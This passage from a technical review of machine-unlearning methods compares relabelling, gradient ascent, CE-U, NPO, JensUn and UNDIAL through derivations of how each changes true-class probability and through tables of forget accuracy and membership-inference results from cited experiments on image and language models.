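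Mirlach and colleagues used a measure that is closer to a paired comparison. For each example, they divided the unlearned model's true-class probability by the average from four models trained only on the retain set. They measured how well this ratio separates forgotten examples from examples that were never in the training data. A score of 50% means the ratio does not separate them at all, and a higher score means the forgotten examples tend to have higher ratios.

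| Share of CIFAR-10 forgotten | Original model (%) | SalUn (%) | Retrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.11 | 50.09 | 49.98 |
| 10% | 59.50 | 53.45 | 50.19 |
| 50% | 56.42 | 52.76 | 50.24 |

By this measure too, SalUn forgot slightly less than retraining did when 10% or 50% of the data were removed. When 1% was removed, its average score matched that of retraining, but the standard deviation across runs was 3.34 points. The score also depends on how forgotten examples compare with unseen ones under the same unlearned model, so it would not change if SalUn lowered confidence on both equally.

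The two papers thus differ on whether SalUn ends above or below the retrained value. They used different datasets and tuned the method separately. SalUn has no term that would steer it to the retrained value, so tuning can be expected to leave a small miss on either side. Mirlach and colleagues object to the whole approach because making a model worse on the forgotten data is not the same as making it behave as if it had never seen that data.

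### Removing part of a class

By contrast, when Dolgova and Stich deleted half or 90% of a single class, random-label unlearning left forget accuracy above the retrained model's in all but one case, even though their rule for choosing each method's settings favoured strong forgetting.

The last two columns of the table give the share of forgotten examples that a membership inference attack classified as unseen. The row for the digit 9 is from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten classes, with the small transformer ViT-Tiny. The other rows are from CIFAR-100 with ResNet-56. All figures are means of five runs.

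| Class and share deleted | Forget accuracy, retrained (%) | Forget accuracy, random-label (%) | Judged unseen, retrained (%) | Judged unseen, random-label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, 50% | 47.4 | 73.2 | 71.3 | 84.9 |
| Oak tree, 50% | 61.1 | 71.5 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Shark, 50% | 54.9 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| Hamster, 50% | 72.7 | 81.3 | 47.3 | 96.4 |
| Road, 50% | 86.1 | 91.4 | 26.3 | 85.7 |
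| Apple, 50% | 79.3 | 88.4 | 35.7 | 94.4 |
| Couch, 90% | 17.2 | 46.4 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Digit 9, 50% | 74.9 | 90.3 | 29.9 | 99.9 |
| Digit 9, 90% | 51.1 | 36.0 | 56.2 | 100.0 |

In the first eight rows, the unlearned model classified more of the forgotten images correctly than the retrained model did, yet the attack classified more of them as unseen. Such attacks usually rely on confidence, so the most likely explanation is that relabelling lowered $p_c$ but left the true class the most probable. The results for plain fine-tuning on the retain set support this explanation. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, fine-tuning also left forget accuracy above the retrained model's, but the attack classified fewer images as unseen than after retraining. After half the apple images were deleted, for example, the attack classified 21.2% as unseen for fine-tuning, 35.7% for retraining and 94.4% for random-label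 unlearning. So random-label unlearning may have pushed $p_c$ below the retrained model's on many of these images, even though its forget accuracy was higher.

The balance formula accounts for much of the SVHN pattern. When half the 9s are forgotten and each image counts equally, lookalike 9s should settle at a true-class probability of 0.50, with about 0.06 for each wrong digit. The model would still classify them correctly but with unusually low confidence. In the experiment, accuracy was 90.3% on forgotten 9s and 92.5% on retained ones, so the model treated the two groups almost alike. When 90% are forgotten, the formula gives all ten digits the same probability, 0.10. Accuracy dropped to 36.0% on forgotten 9s and 36.3% on retained ones.

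The formula fits CIFAR-100 less well. Even when 90% of the couches are forgotten, it gives the true class the highest probability, which agrees with the high forget accuracy. But it also implies that the model would recognise forgotten and retained couches equally often. The model recognised 68.0% of the retained couches and 46.4% of the forgotten ones, so it had partly learned to tell them apart. The gap was much larger when Yu and colleagues forgot a tenth of CIFAR-100, with 97.52% accuracy on the retain set and 31.07% on the forget set. That network had evidently fitted the wrong labels of individual images, as the analysis with free logits assumes.

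The retrained accuracies in the table range from 47% to 86% for CIFAR-100 classes with half their images deleted. Roads are evidently easier to recognise than couches from the remaining half. Accuracy on couches drops to 17% when only a tenth of the class remains. An owner therefore could not set one target forget accuracy for all classes, even when deleting the same share of each.

### Unbalanced forget sets

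Real deletion requests may not be spread evenly across classes. When a customer closes an online shopping account, the data to be forgotten are mostly in the few product categories that the customer liked. Random sampling does not reproduce this imbalance. Yu and colleagues drew 20% of CIFAR-100 at random several times and got nearly equal numbers from each class every time.

They therefore built forget sets in which the number of images from the $k$-th class is proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$. When $\gamma = 0$, each class contributes the same number of images. Larger values take more of the forget set from a few "head" classes and less from the "tail" classes. The CIFAR-100 comparisons with random-label unlearning above used $\gamma = 1/4$, which is only mildly unbalanced. The next table gives SalUn's results with ResNet-18 when 30% of CIFAR-100 is forgotten.

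| $\gamma$ | Retrained forget accuracy (%) | SalUn forget accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.11 | 56.93 | −2.18 |
| 1/4 | 57.13 | 55.19 | −1.94 |
| 1/3 | 56.29 | 54.00 | −2.29 |
| 1/2 | 50.36 | 48.47 | −1.89 |
| 1 | 19.30 | 21.75 | +2.45 |
| 3/2 | 4.43 | 5.75 | +1.32 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 4.79 | +2.97 |

SalUn moves from slightly below the retrained model to slightly above it as the imbalance grows, but the main change is in the retrained model, whose accuracy on the forget set falls from 59% to 1.82%. This happens because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, while a forget set of 15,000 images with $\gamma = 1$ would need about 2,900 from the largest class alone. The head classes must run out, so the owner removes them entirely or almost entirely, and the retrained model can no longer recognise them. Its accuracy is then so low that an unlearning method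 has almost no room to end below it.

The sign does not change in every setting. On Tiny-ImageNet with $\gamma = 1$ and 10% forgotten, SalUn scored 22.68% and random-label unlearning scored 18.50%, both still below the retrained model's 25.63%.

Averages over such a forget set mostly reflect the head classes, which supply most of its images. Yu and colleagues reported results by class size for their method, which reweights each example's random-label loss to counter both kinds of error. The table shows the method's forget accuracy minus the retrained model's, with and without an extra factor that makes the weights react faster for tail classes.

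| $\gamma$ | Extra factor for tail classes | All classes | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | No | +0.18 | +0.51 | −9.98 | −12.19 |
| 3/2 | Yes | +0.20 | +0.69 | −8.04 | −9.46 |
| 2 | No | +1.08 | +1.22 | −12.56 | −18.76 |
| 2 | Yes | +1.14 | +1.33 | −10.71 | −13.04 |

The overall difference is 0.18 points, but the tail classes have a shortfall of 12 points. One passage in the paper describes the middle and tail classes as under-forgotten, but their figures are negative, which means over-forgetting. This pattern is expected because the retrained value $p_c^*$ varies between classes. Most images of a tail class stay in the retain set, so a retrained model still recognises the few forgotten ones, and $p_c$ can fall far below $p_c^*$. For a head class, $p_c^*$ is already close to zero, so $p_c$ cannot fall far below it. A relabelled model may therefore over-forget a customer's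 rare purchases the most.

### Removing a whole class

When the owner removes every example of a class, zero is close to the right target for that class's probability. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* that the retrained model classifies none of the removed images correctly, and they use zero as their target. Zero accuracy shows only that some other class always ranks first, but the probability should also be near zero because retraining never uses the removed class as a correct label and so keeps lowering its logit. In that case, driving $p_c$ toward zero causes no over-forgetting beyond a small tolerance.

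Their experiments with ResNet-18 gave random-label unlearning the forget set alone, which is the setting of Proposition 1.

| | Removed class, training images (%) | Removed class, test images (%) | Other classes, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 0 | 0 | 95.20 |
| CIFAR-10, random-label | 0.10 | 1.60 | 82.18 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | 0 | 0 | 77.64 |
| CIFAR-100, random-label | 1.20 | 1.00 | 66.99 |

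Random-label unlearning nearly matched the retrained model on the removed class, and a higher target for the true-class probability would have made the match worse. When Zhou and colleagues set the target in their own loss to a quarter of the original model's probability, the model still classified 41% of the removed class's training images correctly. At half the original probability, it classified 92% correctly.

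The damage appears in the other classes, where test accuracy dropped by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 11 on CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues trace it to the way the target divides the remaining probability. If $p$ is the target distribution, $q$ the model's output and $u$ the removed class, the loss splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}\big([p_u,\,1-p_u]\,\big\|\,[q_u,\,1-q_u]\big) + (1-p_u)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)$$

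Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ are the probabilities of the other classes rescaled to sum to one. The left term depends only on the removed class, and relabelling gives it the right target, $p_u = 0$. In the right term, relabelling puts all the probability on one arbitrary class, whereas a retrained model would give more probability to classes that resemble the missing one. For instance, an image classifier retrained without dogs in its training data labelled dogs as cats or cows.

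The damage grows with the number of classes removed. After 20 classes were removed from CIFAR-100, random-label unlearning still classified 4.45% of their test images correctly, and its accuracy on the other classes was 59.35%, against 80.35% for retraining. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports a more extreme case with 100 classes removed. Forget accuracy was 0% for the retrained model, 6.3% for random-label unlearning and 10.4% for SalUn, which alone would suggest mild under-forgetting. But accuracy on the classes to be kept was only 14.3% for random-label unlearning and 22.1% for SalUn, against 76.0% for the retrained model.

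## Gradient ascent compared with relabelling

Yu and colleagues extend their conclusion about relabelling to other gradient-based methods, arguing that these differ mainly in how they compute the unlearning gradient, not in how they apply it. This description is fair, since every such method computes a gradient, multiplies it by a step size and subtracts the result from the weights. Gradient ascent also fits, because Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats it as gradient descent with a negative learning rate. Ren adds that descent's convergence guarantees no longer hold when the sign is reversed.

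Relabelling and gradient ascent both lower $p_c$, and neither has a proper stopping point. They differ in how strongly they push at different levels of confidence: relabelling's gradient shrinks as $p_c$ falls, while gradient ascent's grows.

### The push on the true-class logit

Raising the original loss, $-\log p_c$, is the same as running gradient descent on $\log p_c$. The derivative with respect to each logit is

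$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_c & \text{for the true class } c \\ -p_j & \text{for every other class } j \end{cases}$$

Under gradient ascent, the true-class logit falls in proportion to $1 - p_c$, while every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. When $p_c$ is 0.99, ascent lowers the true-class logit with a strength of 0.01, compared with 0.99 for relabelling. When $p_c$ is 0.01, the strength is 0.99 for ascent and 0.01 for relabelling.

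If the logits move freely, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dp_c}{dt} = -p_c\Big((1-p_c)^2 + \sum_{k\neq c} p_k^2\Big)$$

This is never positive, so $p_c$ falls from any starting point. In the earlier three-class example that the model got wrong, relabelling first raised $p_c$ from 0.10 at a rate of 0.06, whereas ascent lowers it at a rate of 0.15. The result for ascent also holds with shared weights. Because ascent minimises $\log p_c$, a small enough step on a single example lowers its $p_c$ in any network. The general claim that unlearning pushes $p_c$ down therefore holds more firmly for ascent than for relabelling.

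Gradient ascent also lacks a stopping point. Relabelling minimises a loss that cannot go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the model fits the wrong label. Ascent minimises $\log p_c$, which has no lower limit. Its gradient on the true-class logit grows toward 1 in magnitude as $p_c$ approaches zero, and stays near that value for as long as the run lasts. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes this objective as unbounded below and without a target. Yang says that ascent's gradients explode at low confidence, but the gradient at the logits does not, because no entry can exceed 1 in magnitude.

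### A long wait and a sudden collapse

With two classes, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2p(1-p)^2$$

The gap between the logits, $u = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, falls at rate $2(1-p) = 2/(1+e^u)$. Separating the variables and integrating gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{p}{1-p} = \text{constant} - 2t$$

The left-hand side is $4.6 + 99 = 103.6$ at $p = 0.99$ and 1 at $p = 0.50$, so $p$ takes 51.3 units of $t$ to fall from 0.99 to 0.50.

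| True-class probability reached, starting from 0.99 | Time under relabelling | Time under ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.2 | 46.2 |
| 0.50 | 2.8 | 51.3 |
| 0.10 | 7.9 | 52.8 |
| 0.01 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| 0.001 | 505 | 55.3 |

Gradient ascent and relabelling take the same time to bring $p$ from 0.99 to 0.01, because ascent's equation is relabelling's with $p$ and $1-p$ exchanged and time reversed. Each method is therefore slow where the other is fast. Ascent spends 46 of its 54 units above 0.90, where both the gradient and the slope of softmax are tiny. It then falls from 0.90 to 0.10 in 6.6 units, the same time relabelling takes, and speeds up until $p$ reaches one third. Ascent has no slow tail, because once $p$ is small the logit gap falls at a steady rate of 2 and each further tenfold reduction in $p$ takes only 1.15 units.

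Gradient ascent takes much longer when the initial confidence is higher. Starting from 0.999 instead of 0.99, it needs 502 units to reach 0.50. Each additional nine in the starting probability multiplies the time by about ten under ascent, but adds about one unit under relabelling.

No single stopping time suits a whole forget set under either method, but the problem is much worse under ascent. For example, two photographs might start with true-class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.995, when a retrained model would give both 0.70. When ascent has brought the first down to 0.70, at $t = 50.2$, the second is still at 0.99. By the time the second reaches 0.70, the first has fallen to about $10^{-42}$. Under relabelling, the second is at 0.80 when the first reaches 0.70, and the first is at 0.60 when the second reaches 0.70.

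These times assume plain gradient steps. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales small gradients, can shorten the initial delay considerably, but it does not prevent the fall afterwards.

### Where the lost probability goes

Relabelling specifies which class gains the probability, whereas under ascent this depends on the model's current predictions. Ascent raises each alternative's logit at a rate equal to its current probability, so the lead of class $a$ over class $b$, $\ln(p_a/p_b)$, grows at the rate $p_a - p_b$. The most probable alternative therefore extends its lead over the others. The table shows how the predictions for the cat photograph change over ascent steps of size 1.

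| Steps taken | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.372 | 0.085 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 0.770 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.972 | 0.022 |

Under gradient ascent, "dog" goes from 2.7 times as probable as "horse" to 44 times as probable. Once $p_c$ is close to zero, the remaining probabilities follow the same replicator equation as the earlier neuron model, in which the largest share keeps growing. If the owner had instead relabelled the photograph "horse", that class would have become the most probable, even though it started as the least probable.

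The probability of "horse" rises at first and then falls. In general, the probability of an alternative $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt} = p_a\Big(p_a + p_c(1-p_c) - \sum_{k\neq c} p_k^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares is at most $(1-p_c)^2$, so every alternative gains probability while $p_c$ is above one half. Below one half, the weaker alternatives can lose probability along with the true class.

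In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect", in which a negative gradient lowers the probability of almost every label and moves it to the most likely ones. The effect is worst when the penalised label was already unlikely. Suppose that, among ten classes, the penalised class has a probability of 0.01, the most likely class has 0.90, and the other eight share 0.09. One ascent step of size 1 raises the most likely class to 0.96. The penalised class can lose at most 0.01, so most of that gain comes from the other eight, whose combined probability drops to 0.04. Continuing ascent on an example the model has already forgotten therefore mostly damages the relative probabilities of the other classes.

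*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect appears in ordinary multiclass logistic regression, so it does not depend on anything peculiar to large networks. The paper also reports that several features of this simple model appear during language model fine-tuning.

But a single step does not establish where a whole run will end. Wang and colleagues examined whole runs on language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they trained to forget a set of invented author profiles using a damped version of ascent. They took the final model's answers to held-out questions and checked, at intervals during the run, whether the current gradient was making those answers more likely. It did so at every checkpoint, so the run headed steadily toward one set of answers. The test is a little circular, since a run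 must on the whole move toward wherever it ends, but it does show that the run did not wander much on the way. When ascent was one half of a loss that also rewarded preferred answers, the ascent term no longer pointed consistently toward the final answers. Squeezing is therefore a less reliable guide to methods that combine ascent with other training.

### Forget accuracy after ascent

The long wait suggests short runs of ascent will forget too little. Yu and colleagues report ascent results for the experiments in which random-label unlearning usually over-forgot.

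| Dataset and network | Share forgotten | Retrained forget accuracy (%) | Ascent forget accuracy (%) | Ascent retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10% | 64.82 | 95.22 | 96.66 |
| | 20% | 62.09 | 95.22 | 96.66 |
| | 30% | 57.13 | 85.51 | 89.24 |
| | 40% | 53.01 | 96.88 | 96.91 |
| | 50% | 48.44 | 96.56 | 96.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 10% | 25.63 | 77.98 | 93.73 |
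| | 20% | 48.87 | 94.61 | 95.41 |
| | 30% | 44.57 | 77.98 | 93.73 |
| | 50% | 40.60 | 95.58 | 95.49 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40% | 65.94 | 58.67 | 84.28 |

Gradient ascent forgot too little in nine of the ten settings, by at least 28 points each time. In six of them, the model classified the forgotten images correctly about as often as the retained ones, so it had hardly changed. The rows for CIFAR-100 at 10% and 20% are identical, as are those for Tiny-ImageNet at 10% and 30%, even in the membership inference scores left out here. Different forget sets would almost never give the same figures to two decimal places, so at least one row in each pair is probably a copying error. The other rows show the same pattern.

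In the CIFAR-10 row, gradient ascent did over-forget, and it also lowered accuracy on data outside the forget set. Retain accuracy fell to 84.28%, compared with 100% after retraining, and test accuracy fell to 67.21%, compared with 78.62%. A larger step size would presumably have produced more forgetting in the other rows too, with similar losses in retain and test accuracy.

Relabelling and ascent erred in opposite directions in nine of the ten settings, all except CIFAR-100 at 50%. Both methods lack a stopping point, but this evidently does not determine which error an owner will see. Ascent usually trains on the forget set alone, and Yu and colleagues predict severe over-forgetting in that setting. Their table does not support this prediction for ascent at the step sizes and run lengths they used.

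### A hundred unlearned models against a hundred retrained ones

A single forget accuracy for each setting cannot show whether ascent would have worked with better tuning. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) ran a full tuning search in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and chose nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. Three sets were random, and the other six contained images with unusually strong influence on the model's predictions. They found these images using a table that estimates how much each training image affects the prediction on every other image.

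They tried 35 combinations of learning rate and run length for plain ascent, and 48 combinations of settings for a version that adds descent on the retain set. For each combination, they produced 100 unlearned models and compared their margins with those of 100 retrained models. The margin measures how far the correct class is ahead of the others. For each image, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' margin distributions, where zero means perfect unlearning. They reported the 95th percentile over images because the average can be low even when a few images have a high divergence.

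Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. No setting produced any sign of unlearning for the images with the strongest influence. On 100 images from another influential group, some runs with added descent improved results on the forget set without breaking the model, but they used about a quarter as much computation as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

Some runs of plain ascent on ten random images came close to the retrained models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion because an owner would have to know the right learning rate and stopping point, and the researchers found both only by comparing with retrained models. They add that the model seems to unlearn images at different rates, so each image would need its own stopping value. The calculation with the two photographs leads to the same conclusion.

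They also warn against testing unlearning on MNIST. Many of its digits are near-duplicates, so the original and retrained models give almost the same outputs on the forget set. A method that takes tiny steps therefore appears to succeed.

### Dependence between forgotten and retained examples

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute these failures to the statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. For a randomly chosen forget set $F$, their first lemma bounds the probability that a retrained model's accuracies on $F$ and on test data differ by $\epsilon$ or more:

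$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_T - \text{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

For 5,000 images, a difference of three percentage points or more has a probability of at most 0.025%, but for ten images the bound is almost uninformative. A method that pushes forget accuracy well below test accuracy therefore moves away from the retrained model. This objection concerns the target, so it applies to relabelling as much as to ascent.

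Their other argument is specific to ascent combined with descent on the retain set. The pair of lookalike photographs from the previous section gives the simplest version. If the model cannot tell a forgotten photograph from a retained one, ascent contributes $\log p$ to the quantity being minimised and the retained photograph contributes $-\kappa \log p$, where $\kappa$ is its relative weight. The total is

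$$(1-\kappa)\log p$$

If $\kappa$ is above 1, $p$ goes to 1 and the model forgets nothing. If $\kappa$ is below 1, $p$ goes to 0 for both photographs. If $\kappa$ is exactly 1, the two gradients cancel and the photographs have no effect on training. With relabelling, $p$ would instead have settled between 0 and 1, at $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$. The all-or-nothing behaviour of gradient ascent resembles the measured results, in which most runs either did nothing or broke the model.

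Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-class linear model with an exponential loss and a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. In the simplest case, the model has one weight $w$ and every example supports the same prediction. The original and retrained models then have the same weight, so the original needs no change. This weight is the solution of $we^w = 1/\lambda$, which is 3.39 for $\lambda = 0.01$. But during unlearning, descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set cancel, and the remaining penalty shrinks the weight to zero.

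With several independent groups of examples, the outcome can be worse. When the owner deletes a tenth of the data, descent-ascent lowers the weight of any group with between about 1 and 11 forgotten examples per 100 retained ones, whereas retraining raises that weight slightly or leaves it unchanged. Even the first step of descent-ascent moves the weight in the wrong direction, so early stopping cannot help.

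Later fine-tuning cannot always repair the damage either. In a four-point example with a small nonlinear model, the owner deletes two of four identical positive examples. Ascent on those two cancels descent on the two that remain, so the model trains as if the whole cluster were absent. It settles on a boundary that misclassifies both remaining examples and gets 10 of 12 right, compared with 11 for retraining. That boundary is a local minimum, so further training on the retain set may not escape it.

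These proofs use very simple models and fix the relative weights of the two sets. Dependence is not needed to explain every failure, since the wait and the collapse appear even with a single example whose logits move freely. But it helps explain why influential images were so much harder to unlearn than the same number of random ones. It is also consistent with the damage to similar examples described earlier, which grows with the square of the inner product.

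### When one step is enough

If dependence is the obstacle, ascent should work on examples that have almost nothing in common. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that it does under strict conditions. The labels are binary, and the inputs have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other. The original training has run long enough to bring the network close to a maximum-margin solution, where the weights are as small as possible while every training example stays at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. The owner then takes a single ascent step of exactly the right size.

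The linear case shows how this works. At a maximum-margin solution, the weight vector is a sum of the training examples,

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$$

where $y_i$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ measures how much example $i$ contributes. The gradient of the loss on example $l$ points along $y_l x_l$, so an ascent step of the right size subtracts $\lambda_l y_l x_l$ and removes that example's contribution. Because the examples are nearly at right angles, the margins of the others barely change. What remains is close to the maximum-margin solution for the retain set, which is also where retraining would lead. For a two-layer network, the proof must also handle neurons that the step switches on or off, and the guarantee is somewhat weaker. To remove several examples, the owner takes one combined step with a separate coefficient for each.

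The retained examples here provide almost no information about the forgotten one, so a retrained model would give it a probability close to one half, and the single step takes it there. More steps would push the probability below that. For the logistic loss, the right step size is $\lambda_l/(1-p_c)$, which grows with confidence and so compensates for ascent's weak gradient. The stopping point comes from knowing $\lambda_l$ for each example, not from ascent itself. Melamed and colleagues varied the step size for a network trained on ten points in 1,000 dimensions, and the match with the retain-set solution worsened as the step moved away from the prescribed size.

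The formal condition on the angles is very strict. For inputs of length about 1, it limits every inner product to at most $0.01/(4mn)$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $n$ the number of neurons. With ten examples and a hundred neurons, the limit is 0.0000025, whereas random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have inner products of around 0.03. The step may well work under looser conditions, as the paper's own experiment suggests. But a network learns to give photographs of the same class similar features, so their inner products are not small, and this similarity lets a retrained model recognise the forgotten ones.

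## Preference, distillation and other bounded losses

Yu and colleagues base their claim about other methods on a general form that combines a forgetting term, an optional term that protects accuracy on the retain set, and an optional penalty for changing the weights. Most of the newer forgetting terms come from work on language models. The same algebra applies to them because a language model classifies the next token at each position in a text. The true class $c$ is the token that came next in the training text, and the loss on an answer is usually a sum over its tokens.

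Many of those tokens, such as "the" or the second half of a common word, are easy to predict from context. A retrained model would still give them a high probability, so zero is the wrong target for them even when the owner wants the fact removed.

### Masking the true token

Cross Entropy Unlearning (CE-U), compared with relabelling earlier, has the same push on the true logit, $p_c$. Its target divides all the probability among the other tokens in their current proportions, so the gradient on another token's logit is

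$$p_i - \frac{p_i}{1-p_c} = -p_i\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

The logit gradient for gradient ascent is $1-p_c$ for the true token and $-p_i$ for each of the others. Multiplying it by $p_c/(1-p_c)$ gives the CE-U gradient, which is also the gradient of $-\log(1-p_c)$. With free logits, CE-U moves the probabilities along the same path as ascent, but at a different speed. It is 99 times as fast when $p_c$ is 0.99 and 1/99 as fast when $p_c$ is 0.01. Both methods drive $p_c$ toward zero, and the most probable alternative gains the most.

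Yang tested CE-U on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with twenty questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all the authors, make it forget some, and compare it with a model trained only on the rest. "Forget quality" is the p-value from a statistical test for a difference between the two models' outputs, and by convention a value above 0.05 counts as a match. CE-U's best results on Llama-2-7B were 0.16 for forgetting 1% of the authors, 0.002 for 5% and 0.00000001 for 10%. Only the smallest task passed, and with just 40 questions the test has little power to detect a difference. The p-value also doesn't show whether the model forgot too much or too little. One of Yang's sample answers suggests too much. When asked where an author was born, the model kept repeating "Honorable member", whereas a model not trained on that author would probably have named a city.

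### A weight that fades as the probability falls

Preference training teaches a language model from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, kept only the rejected half and used the forget set to fill it. If $p_0$ is the probability that the original model gave the true token, their loss (NPO) on a single token is

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_c}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

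where $\beta$ is a positive setting. Differentiating with respect to $\log p_c$ gives a weight

$$W = \frac{2p_c^{\beta}}{p_c^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

and the chain rule multiplies ascent's gradient by it. The push on the true logit is therefore $W(1-p_c)$. At the start $p_c = p_0$, so $W$ is 1 and NPO is the same as ascent. As $p_c$ falls below $p_0$, the weight shrinks toward zero. The table gives the push for a token that started at 0.99.

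| $p_c$ | Relabelling and CE-U | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | NPO, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

NPO with $\beta = 1$ still drives $p_c$ toward zero, but it starts slowly, like ascent, and finishes slowly, like relabelling. In the two-class case with free logits, reducing $p_c$ from 0.99 to 0.50 takes 52.4 units of $t$, compared with 51.3 for ascent and 2.8 for relabelling. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 224 units, compared with 1.2 for ascent and 451 for relabelling.

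When $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight on a single token hardly fades within any realistic range. In practice it fades sooner, because the program computes one weight for the whole answer from the product of its token probabilities. If each of twenty tokens has dropped to half its starting probability, the weight is 0.40. Every token in the answer shares that weight, so sharply lowering the probability of a few tokens also weakens the push on the rest.

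Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this contrast for a two-class linear model whose forgotten examples are nearly orthogonal. The weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. They also prove that NPO becomes ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero. They think some divergence may be unavoidable in unlearning, so they try to slow it.

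Slowing ascent down helped a great deal on TOFU. When Zhang and colleagues removed 1% of the fictional authors, ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then collapsed, while NPO levelled off and stayed there. When they removed 10%, only NPO with added retain-set training kept forget quality above 0.05 without wrecking the model. Slow divergence can thus serve the same purpose as a stopping point during a run of normal length.

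NPO's stability does not always last. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran NPO on MUSE, a benchmark of longer texts. The model's distance from the reference on the forget set stayed flat at first, fell briefly, and then grew as the model broke down. The flat stretch is consistent with the weak initial push.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) groups NPO with gradient ascent. The algebra supports this, because the two gradients on a single token differ only by the factor $W$. With free logits, NPO therefore follows the same path as gradient ascent and also favours the strongest alternative. In one example from the paper, an NPO model answers a question about a withdrawn painkiller with a string of abnormal repeated tokens.

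### Training toward a refusal

JensUn, by Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to answer "No idea". With ordinary cross-entropy this would be relabelling, with the refusal as a fixed wrong label. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. If $r$ is the probability of the refusal token, the loss works out as

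$$L = \log 2 + \tfrac12\big[r\log r-(1+r)\log(1+r)\big]$$

It lies between 0 and $\log 2$, and the push on the true logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = \tfrac12\,p_c\,r\log\frac{1+r}{r}$$

Suppose the refusal is the only alternative, so that $r = 1-p_c$. The push is then 0.023 at $p_c = 0.99$, 0.137 at 0.50 and 0.003 at 0.01, so it is weak when $p_c$ is near 0 or 1. In a real vocabulary, the refusal may start with a probability of one in a million, which makes the push on a token with $p_c = 0.99$ only 0.000007. An optimiser that rescales small gradients can still move the model from this starting point. The loss reaches its minimum when the refusal has probability 1, so $p_c$ goes to zero here too.

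After the first position, JensUn evaluates its loss on the refusal's tokens, each conditioned on the refusal tokens before it. It therefore acts directly on only the first token of the original answer, and any effect on later answer tokens must come through the shared weights.

Yang and Singh disagree about whether the forgetting gradient should be strong when the model is confident. Yang thinks it should, because a confident model has the most to forget. Singh and colleagues point out that their retain-set loss, which compares the model with its original self, has a gradient of zero at the start. Nothing then opposes a strong forgetting gradient, and it does damage that later training may not repair. In their comparison, the KL version of the loss lowered the quality of general answers early in the run and the quality never recovered, while JensUn kept it stable. The disagreement is partly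 about the retain set, because Yang trained on the forget set alone, whereas Singh's argument concerns the balance between the forget and retain losses.

### A teacher that keeps some probability

UNDIAL starts from the original model's logits, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the true token's logit, and trains the model toward the resulting probabilities with cross-entropy. The target stays fixed during the run. Its share for the true token is

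$$q_c = \frac{p_0e^{-\gamma}}{p_0e^{-\gamma}+1-p_0}$$

By the general rule for a target distribution, the push on the true logit is $p_c - q_c$. It disappears when $p_c$ reaches $q_c$ and reverses if $p_c$ falls below $q_c$. UNDIAL therefore has the stopping point that Yu and colleagues say gradient-based unlearning lacks. Dong and colleagues similarly blame the collapse of ascent and NPO on the lack of a clear target.

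Where UNDIAL stops depends on the original model's confidence.

| Original probability $p_0$ | Target with $\gamma = 3$ | Target with $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

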